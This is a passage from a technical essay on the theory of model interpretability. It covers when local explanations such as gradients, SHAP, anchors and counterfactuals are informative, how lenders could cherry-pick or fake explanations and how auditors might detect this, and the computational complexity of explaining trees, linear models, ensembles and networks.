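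At the same reading speed, a model with seven billion eight-bit weights would take about 14 years to read. This is a good reason not to count the weights as an explanation, but the model may have a much shorter description. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate how complex a real environment is. They hypothesize that useful language models cannot be short programs, and note that text generation worked poorly before models became large. They leave partly faithful explanations for future work.

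### Looking for an approximate explanation

A model with high Kolmogorov complexity can still have a short approximation. For example, a model might answer yes when a number between 0 and 1 is below a threshold with a million random decimal digits. Describing this model exactly takes about 3.3 million bits. Rounding the threshold to three decimal places gives a one-line rule that, if the inputs are evenly spread, disagrees with the model on at most one input in 2,000. In Bressan and colleagues' terms, the model is uniformly interpretable at depth 1, with thresholds of finitely many digits as the base class.

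An analyst can therefore show that a short approximation exists by finding one and testing it on fresh inputs. The test does not require the true outcomes, because it compares the approximation's outputs only with the model's. If a small tree disagrees with a hospital's network on 100 of 10,000 new patient records, the analyst can be 95% confident that it disagrees on no more than about 1.2% of such patients.

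## Checking how much a local explanation reveals about a model

A tree that agrees with a network on nearly every input shows an analyst how the network behaves in general. A bank customer who asks why her loan application failed usually gets an explanation of only that decision. Such an explanation can pass the usual check, fidelity to the model, and still be worthless. For example, "The model rejected you because your score was below zero" is true but tells the customer only that she was rejected, which she already knew.

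Günther and colleagues therefore ask what an observer can rule out after seeing an explanation. The observer starts with a function class $F$, which contains every function that the model could be, as far as she knows. She learns the model's output for one input $x_0$ and discards the functions that give a different output there, which leaves a set $F_{\text{predict}}$. She then sees the explanation and discards the functions that it doesn't fit, which leaves $F_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if

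$$\mathfrak R_n(F_{\text{explain}}) < \mathfrak R_n(F_{\text{predict}}),$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity for samples of $n$ inputs, or how well the best function in the set matches random signs on average.

In a small case, the sample is a single point, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The observer knows that $f(0) = 0$, and the explanation is the gradient at 0, which for one input is the slope. Suppose she also knows that the model is linear with a slope between −1 and 1, so that $f(x) = wx$. Whatever the random sign, the best choice of $w$ scores $|x|$, so the complexity is the average of $|x|$, which is 1/2. Once she learns the slope, only one function is left. Its product with a random sign averages 0, so the complexity falls to 0.

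Now suppose she knows only that the model is differentiable and that its outputs lie between −1 and 1. A function can leave 0 with any slope and still bend sharply enough to reach 1 or −1 by the sample point. The complexity is therefore 1 both before and after she learns the slope, so the explanation is uninformative.

Günther and colleagues use complexity because even an uninformative explanation can rule out some models. A decision tree's output is constant between splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ rules out the trees with a split exactly at $x_0$. But moving such a split very slightly gives a tree with the same outputs on the sample, so ruling out the original tree doesn't change the complexity.

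### How sharply the model can bend

Between the linear functions and all differentiable functions are those whose slope can change only at a limited rate. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for these functions if the slope itself also has a limit. To see how informative, take the same single sample point and let the slope stay between −1 and 1 and change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. If the observer learns that the slope at 0 is 0, the highest value the function can reach at $x$ is $\beta x^2/2$, until its slope hits the limit of 1. Averaging over $x$ gives these complexities:

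| Limit on bending ($\beta$) | Before the explanation | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.452 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation counts as informative in every row but the last, although at $\beta = 100$ it lowers the complexity by only 1%. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries, and leave open which values of $\beta$ allow explanations that are useful in practice.

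A model can also look simple from a distance and still have misleading gradients. The function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$$

is never more than 0.001 from a straight line with slope 0.5, but its gradient at 0 is 10.5. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all such "noisy" linear functions. The trouble here is that the gradient describes too small a region. Someone who compared the outputs at −0.1 and 0.1 would estimate a slope between 0.49 and 0.51, which is nearly right.

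If the observer can't assume that the model's gradient changes slowly, the provider can add a guarantee to the explanation. Günther and colleagues call a gradient locally stable if it comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. For example, a provider might state that the gradient is 0.3 and changes by at most 1 per unit within a distance of 0.2. The observer can then calculate that moving 0.2 to the right raises the output by between 0.04 and 0.08. With this guarantee, gradients become informative even if she knows only that the model's slope has some limit.

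### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP values depend on much more of the model than a gradient does. The common version replaces some of the applicant's features with values from other people and measures the average change in the output. The SHAP values for all features add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the model's average output.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features vary continuously, a random sample almost never contains such an input. A deep tree can therefore use tiny leaves to fit any labels on the sample without changing its outputs on the inputs that affect SHAP, then adjust its outputs elsewhere to restore the average. A shallow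 tree may not have enough leaves to make that adjustment, so SHAP is informative if the observer knows that the tree has limited depth and the sample is large enough.

The same problem affects even generalised additive models, which should be the best case for SHAP. In these models, each SHAP value is the height of one feature's curve at the applicant's position, minus the curve's average height. But if each curve can be a tree of any depth, its height at one position doesn't limit its height elsewhere.

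SHAP can also depend on inputs that never occur. Suppose a model uses a person's height in both centimetres and inches. Calculating SHAP values can involve running the model on someone who is 180 centimetres and 60 inches tall, which is impossible. A provider could change the model's outputs for such inputs, and so change how SHAP divides credit between the two features, without changing any prediction for a real person. Günther and colleagues give a two-feature example of this kind in which SHAP is uninformative even to an observer who knows the grid on which the model is constant.

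An anchor consists of a rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income above £30,000 and no missed payments", and the rule's precision. The precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same answer as the applicant. If it is below 100%, the anchor is uninformative about a deep tree, because the tree can put the exceptions wherever they are needed to fit the sample. An anchor with 100% precision is informative if its rule covers some share of the population, because it fixes the answer for everyone the rule covers.

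A counterfactual, such as the same applicant being approved with a higher income, reveals the model's output at only one more point. A deep tree or an arbitrary continuous function can fit that point without being any more restricted elsewhere. A tree of depth 3 has only eight leaves, so fitting the extra point can prevent it from fitting some labellings of seven or more others. A counterfactual is much more informative if it is provably the nearest one, since everyone closer to the applicant must then get the same answer as she did. Practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

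| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the observer knows | Informative if the provider adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function or polynomial with bounded outputs | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes (bounded curvature) | A guarantee of local stability, if the slope has a limit |
| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth | No repair proved |
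| Anchor with precision below 100% | A tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth | A rule with 100% precision |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function with bounded outputs | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope (Lipschitz continuity) and the counterfactual's exact score | Proof that no nearer input changes the answer |

Some of these positive results are weaker than they look in the table. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, but only for samples with nearly one point per cell. With ten features, each divided into ten intervals, that is about ten billion points.

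### Whether a fall in complexity is the right test

Günther and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than the theorems support. They conclude that an observer can't deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless a developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. They also find it hard to imagine that such explanations could satisfy the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

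Suppose an anchor covers half of all applicants with a precision of 99%. If you predict that the next applicant it covers will get the same answer, you will be right 99% of the time, whatever the model is. Yet this anchor is uninformative for deep trees, because the complexity stays at 1. A perfect anchor that covers one applicant in a million is informative, because it lowers the complexity from 1 to 0.9999995, even though most people would rather have the first anchor.

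The definition gives this odd ranking because Rademacher complexity allows a different function for each sample. However rare the exceptions to the 99% rule are, some tree has them exactly at the sample points. A bank chooses its model before the next applicant arrives, so it can't place the exceptions to match her data. The worst case would be the right one to consider if a dishonest provider could see an auditor's test cases in advance and build the model to suit them.

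A SHAP explanation can reveal important facts about a model even if it counts as uninformative under the test. Suppose that a model's scores run from −1 to 1, with approval above 0. An applicant who knows her own score can subtract the sum of her SHAP values from it to find the model's average score. If that average is −0.9, the model approves at most 10% of applicants, because a larger share of scores above 0 would pull the average higher.

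Günther and colleagues also claim that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. This is true for gradients, because a function can bend sharply near each of the explained points, but it is false for anchors. Suppose that an approved applicant gets two:

- "Income above £30,000" covers 20% of applicants and has a precision of 72%.
- "Income above £30,000 and no missed payments" covers 16% of applicants and has a precision of 90%.

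The approved applicants covered by the first rule make up 14.4% of the population ($0.72 \times 20\%$), and so do those covered by the second ($0.90 \times 16\%$). The model must therefore have rejected everyone in the 4% of the population with high incomes and a missed payment. Each anchor alone is uninformative for deep trees, but together they determine the model's answer for everyone in that group.

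The test can also be too generous. The gradient of a linear model with a million features identifies the model completely, but nobody could read it. Günther and colleagues don't consider human readers, and they describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The 99% anchor shows that informativeness isn't always necessary, at least for someone who wants to predict the model's next answer.

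The theorems in their paper, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, concern what the observer knows about the model, not how simple the model is, so the title can mislead. Even if the model is a straight line, its gradient is uninformative to an observer who thinks the model could be any differentiable function. A class of functions that bend slowly enough for gradients to be informative may still contain very accurate models. Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers with low curvature and high accuracy, so their results don't establish claim C (gaining accuracy means losing interpretability).

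### Testing an explanation on a question

A more direct test is to choose something a person wants to know about the model and check whether the explanation helps her find out. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) did this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods such as SHAP that divide a prediction's full difference from a baseline among the features, and that explain a sum of models by adding up their explanations. They proved that, for moderately rich classes of models, conclusions drawn from such explanations can be no better than random guesses.

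An example with one feature shows how this happens. Suppose the feature is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the two models are $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = -x$. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output, so at the input 0 it is 0 for both models. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second, so any rule that predicts the direction of the change from the SHAP value must be wrong about one of them.

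She could answer the question by running the model again at 0.01, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct queries once the question is clear. She could also use the gradient, which is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second. The gradient is therefore enough for a question about very small changes, even though it reveals nothing about distant inputs when the model could be any differentiable function.

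### Explanations that hold over wide regions

An explanation is more useful if it applies to many inputs. Nagarajan and Li connect the width of that region to the generalisation gap. For each input $x'$, they take a simple explanation $g_{x'}$, usually a linear model, that approximates the complex model $f$ nearby. To measure its quality, they pick a real input $x$ from the data distribution and a point $x'$ near it, and then check how well the explanation made for $x'$ predicts the model's output at $x$:

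$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \text{ near } x}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big].$$

Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity measures how far explanations made for altered copies of a real input differ from the model on that real input, so lower values are better. The usual measure makes an explanation for the real input and tests it on the altered copies. Those copies may be unrealistic, such as a person whose height is listed as both 180 centimetres and 60 inches, so an explanation can get a poor score for failing to match the model on cases that never arise.

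If $f$ has outputs between $-B$ and $B$, then with high probability its mean squared error on new data is at most

$$4\,(\text{training error}) + 2\,\text{MNF} + 4\,\text{MNF}_{\text{train}} + O\big(B\,\rho\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(G)\ln m\big),$$

where $\text{MNF}_{\text{train}}$ is the same measure averaged over the $m$ training inputs, and $G$ is the class of simple explanations. The capacity of the complex model's own class, which makes the usual bounds so loose for neural networks, doesn't appear.

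The factor $\rho$ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if every training input has the same neighbourhood and $\sqrt m$ if no two neighbourhoods overlap. In a simple case where each neighbourhood covers a share $s$ of the data, $\rho$ is $1/\sqrt s$. With 10,000 examples and a complexity of 0.01 for the simple class, the last term is then as follows, leaving out $B$, constants and logarithms:

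| Share of the data in each neighbourhood | $\rho$ | Last term |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 |

When each neighbourhood covers 1% of the data, the penalty in the bound is about as large as for fitting 100 separate linear models. Shrinking the neighbourhoods makes the explanations more accurate but raises $\rho$, so the bound is good only if simple explanations stay accurate over wide neighbourhoods. Nagarajan and Li describe a function as more complex if linear explanations approximate it well only in smaller neighbourhoods. The noisy linear function counts as simple by this description, despite its misleading gradients, because one line fits it to within 0.001 everywhere.

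This comes closer than VC dimension or description length to measuring something readers care about. A loan officer who understands one explanation can apply it to more customers if it holds over a wider region, and a wider region also tightens the bound. But the bound limits the error on new data only relative to the training error, so it doesn't show that easily explained models are accurate. A model that gives everyone the same score has perfect explanations over the widest possible region, but its training error may be very high.

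Even with perfect explanations, the bound allows the error on new data to be four times the training error. It is useless for images, where the neighbourhoods that people use in practice hardly overlap. On several smaller regression data sets, Nagarajan and Li found widths at which $\rho$ grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$ without a sharp rise in the explanations' error. With 10,000 examples, $m^{0.2}$ is about 6, compared with 100 for $\sqrt m$. When $\rho$ grows as $m^{0.2}$, ten times the data roughly halves the bound's last term.

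### Explanations that overfit

An explanation can also overfit. LIME avoids this because it can generate as many altered inputs as necessary. Methods such as MAPLE instead fit every explanation to one fixed set of real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input being explained. If only three real inputs are close enough to count, a linear explanation may fit them perfectly but be wrong about another nearby input.

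Nagarajan and Li prove a second bound for this case. The explanations' error on new inputs is at most their error on the inputs used to fit them, plus a term of order $\rho\,\mathfrak R_S(G)\ln m$. Wider neighbourhoods again help because each explanation then draws on more data. The bound assumes the model was trained on separate data. It limits the average error across explanations, so a particular customer could still receive a poor explanation.

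They tested this with neural networks, fitting the explanations to half of the held-out data and checking them on the other half. The gap in error between the two halves shrank in most cases as the neighbourhoods widened. The error on the fitting half rose steadily, as expected when a line has to fit a wider region, but the error on the other half fell over some ranges of widths. An analyst who chose the width using only the fitting half would make the neighbourhoods too narrow.

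### Using explanations to train the model

Someone who knows part of the right explanation can use it to restrict the learner. A doctor might require that predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises, which is a constraint on the model's gradient. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyses how such constraints reduce the Rademacher complexity of the model class, and works out the reduction for gradient constraints on linear models and two-layer networks.

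In the earlier example, linear functions $f(x) = wx$ with slopes from −1 to 1 had a complexity of 1/2. If the slope can't be negative, the complexity falls to 1/4, because the best function scores $|x|$ when the random sign matches the sign of $x$ and 0 otherwise. The learner therefore needs less data for the same guarantee. But if the true slope is −0.5, the constraint raises the approximation error, because the best function left is the flat line.

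Requiring a particular explanation is therefore another way to choose an interpretable class $H_I$, and it can reduce or improve accuracy for the same reasons. Günther and colleagues' result implies that constraining the gradient at one input would not usefully narrow the class of all differentiable functions. Pukdee and colleagues' constraints narrow a class more because they apply across the distribution of inputs.

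### Auditing explanations

The explanations so far have been honest, but a bank that wants to hide something could send its customers explanations that have little to do with its model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied whether customers or an auditor could discover this by pooling the decisions and explanations customers received and checking them for consistency. They proved that this can take an enormous number of cases, especially when there are many features, and that the number depends on how small a region each explanation covers.

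To check an explanation against someone else's decision, the auditor needs another customer it applies to. If it covers 1% of customers, a pool of about 300 others gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it covers one in a million, the same chance requires a pool of about three million. Coverage shrinks quickly as an explanation sets conditions on more features. If it sets conditions on 20 independent features, and a tenth of the population meets each condition, it covers one person in $10^{20}$.

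An auditor who can run the model on invented customers doesn't have to wait for real ones. But a provider can also exploit invented inputs. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, cite work on models that discriminate against real people but look fair under LIME and SHAP, because these methods rely on altered inputs that are often unrealistic.

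Hinns and colleagues study a subtler form of deception, in which every explanation is true. In their example, a lender called Bob rejects Alice and tells her that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is correct, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, and this one changes one feature instead of two. Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the best available one by the provider's true criterion.

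Bob can hide this by choosing the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, the counterfactual with the fewest changes alters the applicant's gender, but the one with the smallest total distance from the applicant does not. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who sees only the second counterfactual has no obvious reason to object.

A small audit can miss deception even when the provider shares the code and commits to one stated criterion. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided counterfactuals involving sex, relationship or marital status. The first ten cases showed no sign of this, but a better counterfactual was available in eight of the first 100. If 8% of cases expose the deception, an audit of ten random cases misses it about 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of catching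 it.

Quality scores are a poor substitute for checking individual cases. In a separate experiment, Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, because the software stops at the first counterfactual it finds and its random choices strongly affect which one that is. They recommend that providers commit to a procedure in advance, including the random seeds, and that each industry agree on standards.

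They also describe a special case in which learning theory could expose a false report. Suppose that a lender claims to use a linear model, but its counterfactuals show these decisions:

| Applicant | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | €40,000 | Reject |
| Woman | €60,000 | Approve |
| Man | €40,000 | Approve |
| Man | €60,000 | Reject |

No linear model can produce these decisions. The two approved applicants are a man and a woman with a combined income of €100,000, and so are the two rejected ones. A linear model must give both pairs the same total score, but the approved pair needs a higher total than the rejected pair. So the auditor can conclude, without seeing the model, that the lender's claim is false.

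The auditor catches the lender because the lender said that the model was linear. Hinns and colleagues present this as a consequence of a limit on the VC dimension, but that limit alone isn't enough to catch the lender. Linear models with two features have a VC dimension of 3, so they can't produce every labelling of four applicants. Another class with a VC dimension of 3 or less can still produce the particular labelling in the table. For example, a class that contains only the lender's actual model has a VC dimension of 0 and produces exactly those decisions.

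The check also detects only explanations that contradict the stated class, so it can miss cherry-picked ones. A linear model can give weight to income, years of work and gender together, so Bob's letter to Alice is consistent with one even though he withheld the explanation that mentioned her gender.

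## Comparing model classes by the computation that explaining them takes

A lender that wants to send each rejected applicant the best counterfactual has to find it first. This takes a fraction of a second for a linear model, but may take too long to be practical for a large neural network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) bases its definition of interpretability on this difference. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another, for a given question about predictions, if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first class.

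They consider models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output, and four questions:

- Smallest change: how few features have to change to flip the prediction?
- Smallest sufficient set: how few features guarantee the prediction, whatever values the others take?
- Sufficiency check: does a particular set of features guarantee the prediction?
- Count: with some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest get a "yes"?

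The smallest change is a counterfactual, and a sufficient set is an anchor with 100% precision. The count gives an anchor's precision if all inputs are equally likely.

To compare difficulty, Barceló and colleagues use standard classes of problems:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes", though finding one may take far longer.
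- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
- $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also get instant answers to NP problems.
- #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, which most theorists believe are harder still.

A problem is complete for a complexity class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, but nearly all complexity theorists believe they do.

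| Question | Decision diagrams and trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Sufficiency check | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The diagrams are trees whose branches may rejoin, as in the 39-question diagram for parity, and no path tests the same feature twice. Every question is harder to answer for networks than for diagrams, and every question except the count is harder for networks than for linear classifiers. These results agree with the usual ranking and support a version of claim A (more complex models are harder to understand) in which the reader is a computer.

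### Finding a smallest sufficient set

Suppose a lender gives 3 points for a high income, subtracts 5 for a missed payment and 2 for an existing loan, and approves anyone with a score of at least 0. An applicant has a high income, no missed payments and an existing loan, so she scores 1 and the lender approves her.

We can find her smallest sufficient set by first ranking the features by how many points she would lose if each one changed. She would lose 5 points for a missed payment and 3 for a low income, but gain 2 for paying off the other loan. We then fix the features in that order, starting with the largest loss, until she would score at least 0 even with the worst values of the others.

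| Features fixed | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| None | −7 |
| No missed payments | −2 |
| No missed payments, high income | 1 |

The smallest sufficient set is therefore "no missed payments and a high income". This method works for any linear classifier because each feature adds to the score separately, so replacing a fixed feature with one higher in the ranking never makes the worst case worse. Even with 1,000 features, a program only has to sort them and do some addition.

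In a network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so no single ranking of the features works. A brute-force search for a sufficient set of ten features out of 30 has about 30 million sets to try, each with about a million ways of filling in the other 20 features. The search can therefore take up to about 30 trillion runs of the network.

The proof that checking sufficiency is hard, and not just slow by blind search, uses the fact that networks can compute any logical formula. A unit that computes $\max(0, 1-x)$ turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which is "not". A unit that computes $\max(0, x_1+x_2-1)$ outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is "and". We can therefore build a network for any formula and check whether the empty set is sufficient for a "yes", which it is exactly when the formula is true for every input. A fast sufficiency check for networks would thus identify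 every formula that is always true, which is a coNP-complete problem. Finding the smallest sufficient set also requires a search over sets.

### Why trees and linear models have no clear order

Counting the inputs that a decision tree classifies as "yes" is easy because each input reaches exactly one leaf. With 20 binary features, a leaf that comes after three tests receives $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ of the possible inputs, and a program only has to add these numbers for the leaves labeled "yes". For a linear classifier, the program must count the combinations of weights whose total reaches a threshold. This is the knapsack counting problem, which is #P-complete.

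The order reverses for the smallest sufficient set. The features on an applicant's path through a tree always guarantee the prediction, but a smaller set may do so too. For example, a tree might test income first and then, on both branches, approve anyone without a missed payment. An approved applicant's path contains both features, but having no missed payments is enough to guarantee approval. In a large tree, no ranking of the features reliably finds the smallest sufficient set.

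Both differences in the table matter less in practice than they appear to. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is fast for linear classifiers whose weights are small whole numbers, as in a medical risk score. For other weights, a fast method can approximate the count as closely as the user likes. Under standard assumptions, neither result extends to networks. In a tree with five levels, the path already gives an explanation with at most five features, so finding the smallest explanation only requires checking sets of four or fewer. Such a tree has at most 31 splits, so there are at most 36,456 of these sets, and a computer can check them almost instantly. NP-completeness is therefore no obstacle for a tree that a person could read.

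The complexity classes in the table don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the problems are already hard for networks with a few layers. Using a finer classification, Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. The proof assumes that the weights have few digits and that certain complexity classes differ, and it doesn't show that the problem is harder for seven layers than for six.

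### Models that vote

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, applied the definition to ensembles, in which several models vote on the answer. They proved that single trees are strictly more interpretable than ensembles of trees for the same four questions and for calculating SHAP values. The same holds for linear models, except for the count and SHAP, which are already hard for one linear model. Networks show no such gap, because merging several voting networks into one larger network is quick.

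An analyst might try to simplify an ensemble by making each model smaller. This doesn't help in the worst case, since all five problems stay hard even if every model in the vote has a constant size. Reducing the number of models helps with trees but not with linear models:

| Question | A fixed number of trees | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check, smallest change | Polynomial time | Hard from two models |
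| Smallest sufficient set | NP-hard from one tree | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete from five models |
| Count, SHAP | Polynomial time | Hard from one model |

The method for trees goes through every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 32 leaves each have 32,768 combinations, but a forest of 100 such trees, the number in Breiman's example, has about $10^{150}$. "Polynomial time" therefore applies only to very small forests. Bassan and colleagues advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when explanations matter. That makes sense for computing explanations, but their theorems can't show that people would find the deep trees easier to read.

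Checking whether any input satisfies two linear models at once can be hard, because together the models can test for an exact total. Suppose one model accepts an applicant if the weights of the applicant's features add up to at least 1,000,000, the other accepts if they add up to at most 1,000,000, and approval requires both. Someone can be approved only if some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000. Deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. The problem is hard only when the weights are large or very precise. If they are all small whole numbers, a program can keep track of both models' totals at once and find the answer quickly.

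### One prediction or the whole model

A guarantee for every possible input can be stricter than anyone needs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore score a set of features $S$ by how often it leads to the same prediction. For one applicant $x$, the value of the set is

$$v(S) = \Pr_z\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ matches } x \text{ on } S\big],$$

where $z$ is a random input. The task is to find a small set with a value of at least $\delta$, say 95%. The global version averages $v(S)$ over all applicants, so it measures how well the features in $S$ determine the model's predictions in general.

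The three-feature lender shows how the two versions differ if all inputs are equally likely:

| Features fixed | Value for the applicant | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Other loan | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Missed payments | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Missed payments, other loan | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Fixing the other loan lowers the value for this applicant because the loan counts against her. But fixing another feature can never lower the average over applicants, a property called monotonicity. Fixing the features in $S$ divides the applicants into groups that match on $S$. If the model approves a share $p$ of a group, two random members get the same decision with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Fixing another feature splits the groups further, which can't lower the average of this probability.

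Monotonicity makes a simple search reliable. The search starts with all the features and drops one at a time for as long as the value stays at or above $\delta$. Suppose two features each have three equally likely values, A, B and C, and the model approves applicants if both features are A or neither is. For an approved applicant with two As, fixing both features gives a value of 1, fixing one gives 1/3 and fixing none gives 5/9. With $\delta = 0.5$, the search stops at two features because dropping either one takes the value below $\delta$, although the empty set's value is above it. If the value is monotonic, the search stops only when no proper subset of the remaining features has a value of at least $\delta$.

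Such a set is called subset-minimal. It may not be the smallest, because a different set may be smaller. Finding or approximating the smallest set depends on how much each feature adds. In the table, fixing the other loan adds 0.03 to the average by itself and 0.06 once missed payments are fixed. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, if features are independent, a feature's contribution to the global value never shrinks as the set grows, a property called supermodularity. For global contrastive sets (features whose changes tend to alter predictions), the contribution never grows, which is called submodularity. The local values have neither property.

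Their main theorems follow from this contrast:

- For a decision tree with independent features, a program can find a subset-minimal global sufficient set in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no program can do the same for every single prediction.
- For networks and tree ensembles, the same contrast holds for both sufficient and contrastive sets, if the probabilities come from a fixed data set.
- For the smallest global contrastive set, under the added assumption of independence, a greedy search finds one that is larger by at most a factor of order $\ln |D|$, where $|D|$ is the number of records. The factor for sufficient sets has an extra term that depends on how much the features' contributions vary. For a single prediction, no fast method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even with one record.

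The results for networks are surprising, but using a fixed data set has drawbacks. If only real records count as matches and every applicant has a different exact income, fixing income leaves one record, so the model's output can't vary and income alone is a sufficient set for any model. The program can avoid this by mixing values from different records, as if the features were independent, but then, like SHAP, it may test the model on combinations of values that no real person could have. A global set also doesn't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

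### Hard to compute and hard to read

In the published reviews of Barceló and colleagues' paper (NeurIPS, 2020), one referee objected that the paper links interpretability to computation by definition, without examining whether the link is a good one. Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability relates to common beliefs, and don't claim that their notion is the right one.

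Another referee gave a counterexample. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has every item on at least one of several lists, and no list requires an item to be absent. This rule is easy to read, and the smallest sufficient set for an approved applicant is the shortest list she satisfies. For a rejected applicant, it is the smallest set of missing items that includes at least one from every list, and finding that set is NP-hard.

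An explanation can be easy to compute but too long to use. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, where the first has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1 each. The model says "yes" if the total is at least 1,250. For an input with every feature present, the smallest set of features that guarantees a "yes" has 251 members, the first feature and any 250 others. A program can find such a set immediately, but it is too long for anyone to hold in mind. If the explanation only has to be right for 99.9999% of the inputs that match it, the first feature is enough.

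The hardness results also concern the worst case, so some networks in the hard class are trivial to explain, such as one whose weights are all zero. For ordinary networks, software can look for a subset-minimal set by freeing one feature at a time and checking whether the prediction could change. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes each check as a problem for a network verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for every input in a region.

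Exact verifiers become too slow as networks grow. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates bounds on how much the network's outputs could change, which are quick to compute but wider than necessary. Any feature the method discards is irrelevant within the chosen region, though it may keep some irrelevant ones. It produced explanations for a ResNet, a deep image-recognition network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where exact methods are intractable. The guarantee covers only inputs close to the original image, so it is weaker than that of a sufficient set in Barceló and colleagues' sense.

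### Hard to compute and high in capacity

Computational hardness and capacity are different measures, and they can rank model classes in opposite orders. Linear classifiers on 100 yes-or-no features have a VC dimension of 101. Decision trees with up to 10,000 leaves on the same features have a VC dimension of at least 10,000, because we can take one tree with 10,000 leaves, pick an input that reaches each leaf, and label the leaves in any way. The trees therefore have at least about 100 times the capacity, but counting is in P for trees and #P-complete for linear classifiers.

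Pairs of linear classifiers make a more convincing comparison, since counting for single linear classifiers is easy to approximate. Suppose an applicant is approved only if both classifiers in a pair give a positive output. By a standard bound, the VC dimension of such pairs on 100 features is at most about 1,050, far below that of the trees. Yet even the sufficiency check is coNP-complete for these pairs, but in P for trees of any size.

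The rankings differ because VC dimension depends only on which functions a class contains, while computation time also depends on how those functions are written down. A tree lists its regions. With 10,000 regions, the trees can fit 10,000 arbitrary labels, but a program can also answer the question by going through the list. A pair of linear classifiers has only 202 adjustable numbers, but it does not list its regions, which depend on how those numbers add up.

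## Measuring capability against circuit size in language models

Language models have no readable competitor, so researchers can instead train a series of language models that are easier or harder to trace and check how well each one predicts text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, measuring how large a circuit each model needs for a set of simple behaviours. They assumed that a smaller circuit is easier to understand.

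### Training with most weights at zero

Their models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. Neurons read from the list and write back to it, while attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer with 2,048 numbers in each list, every neuron has 2,048 weights for reading and another 2,048 for writing. Each neuron can take part in many unrelated computations, and understanding what it does requires considering all of them.

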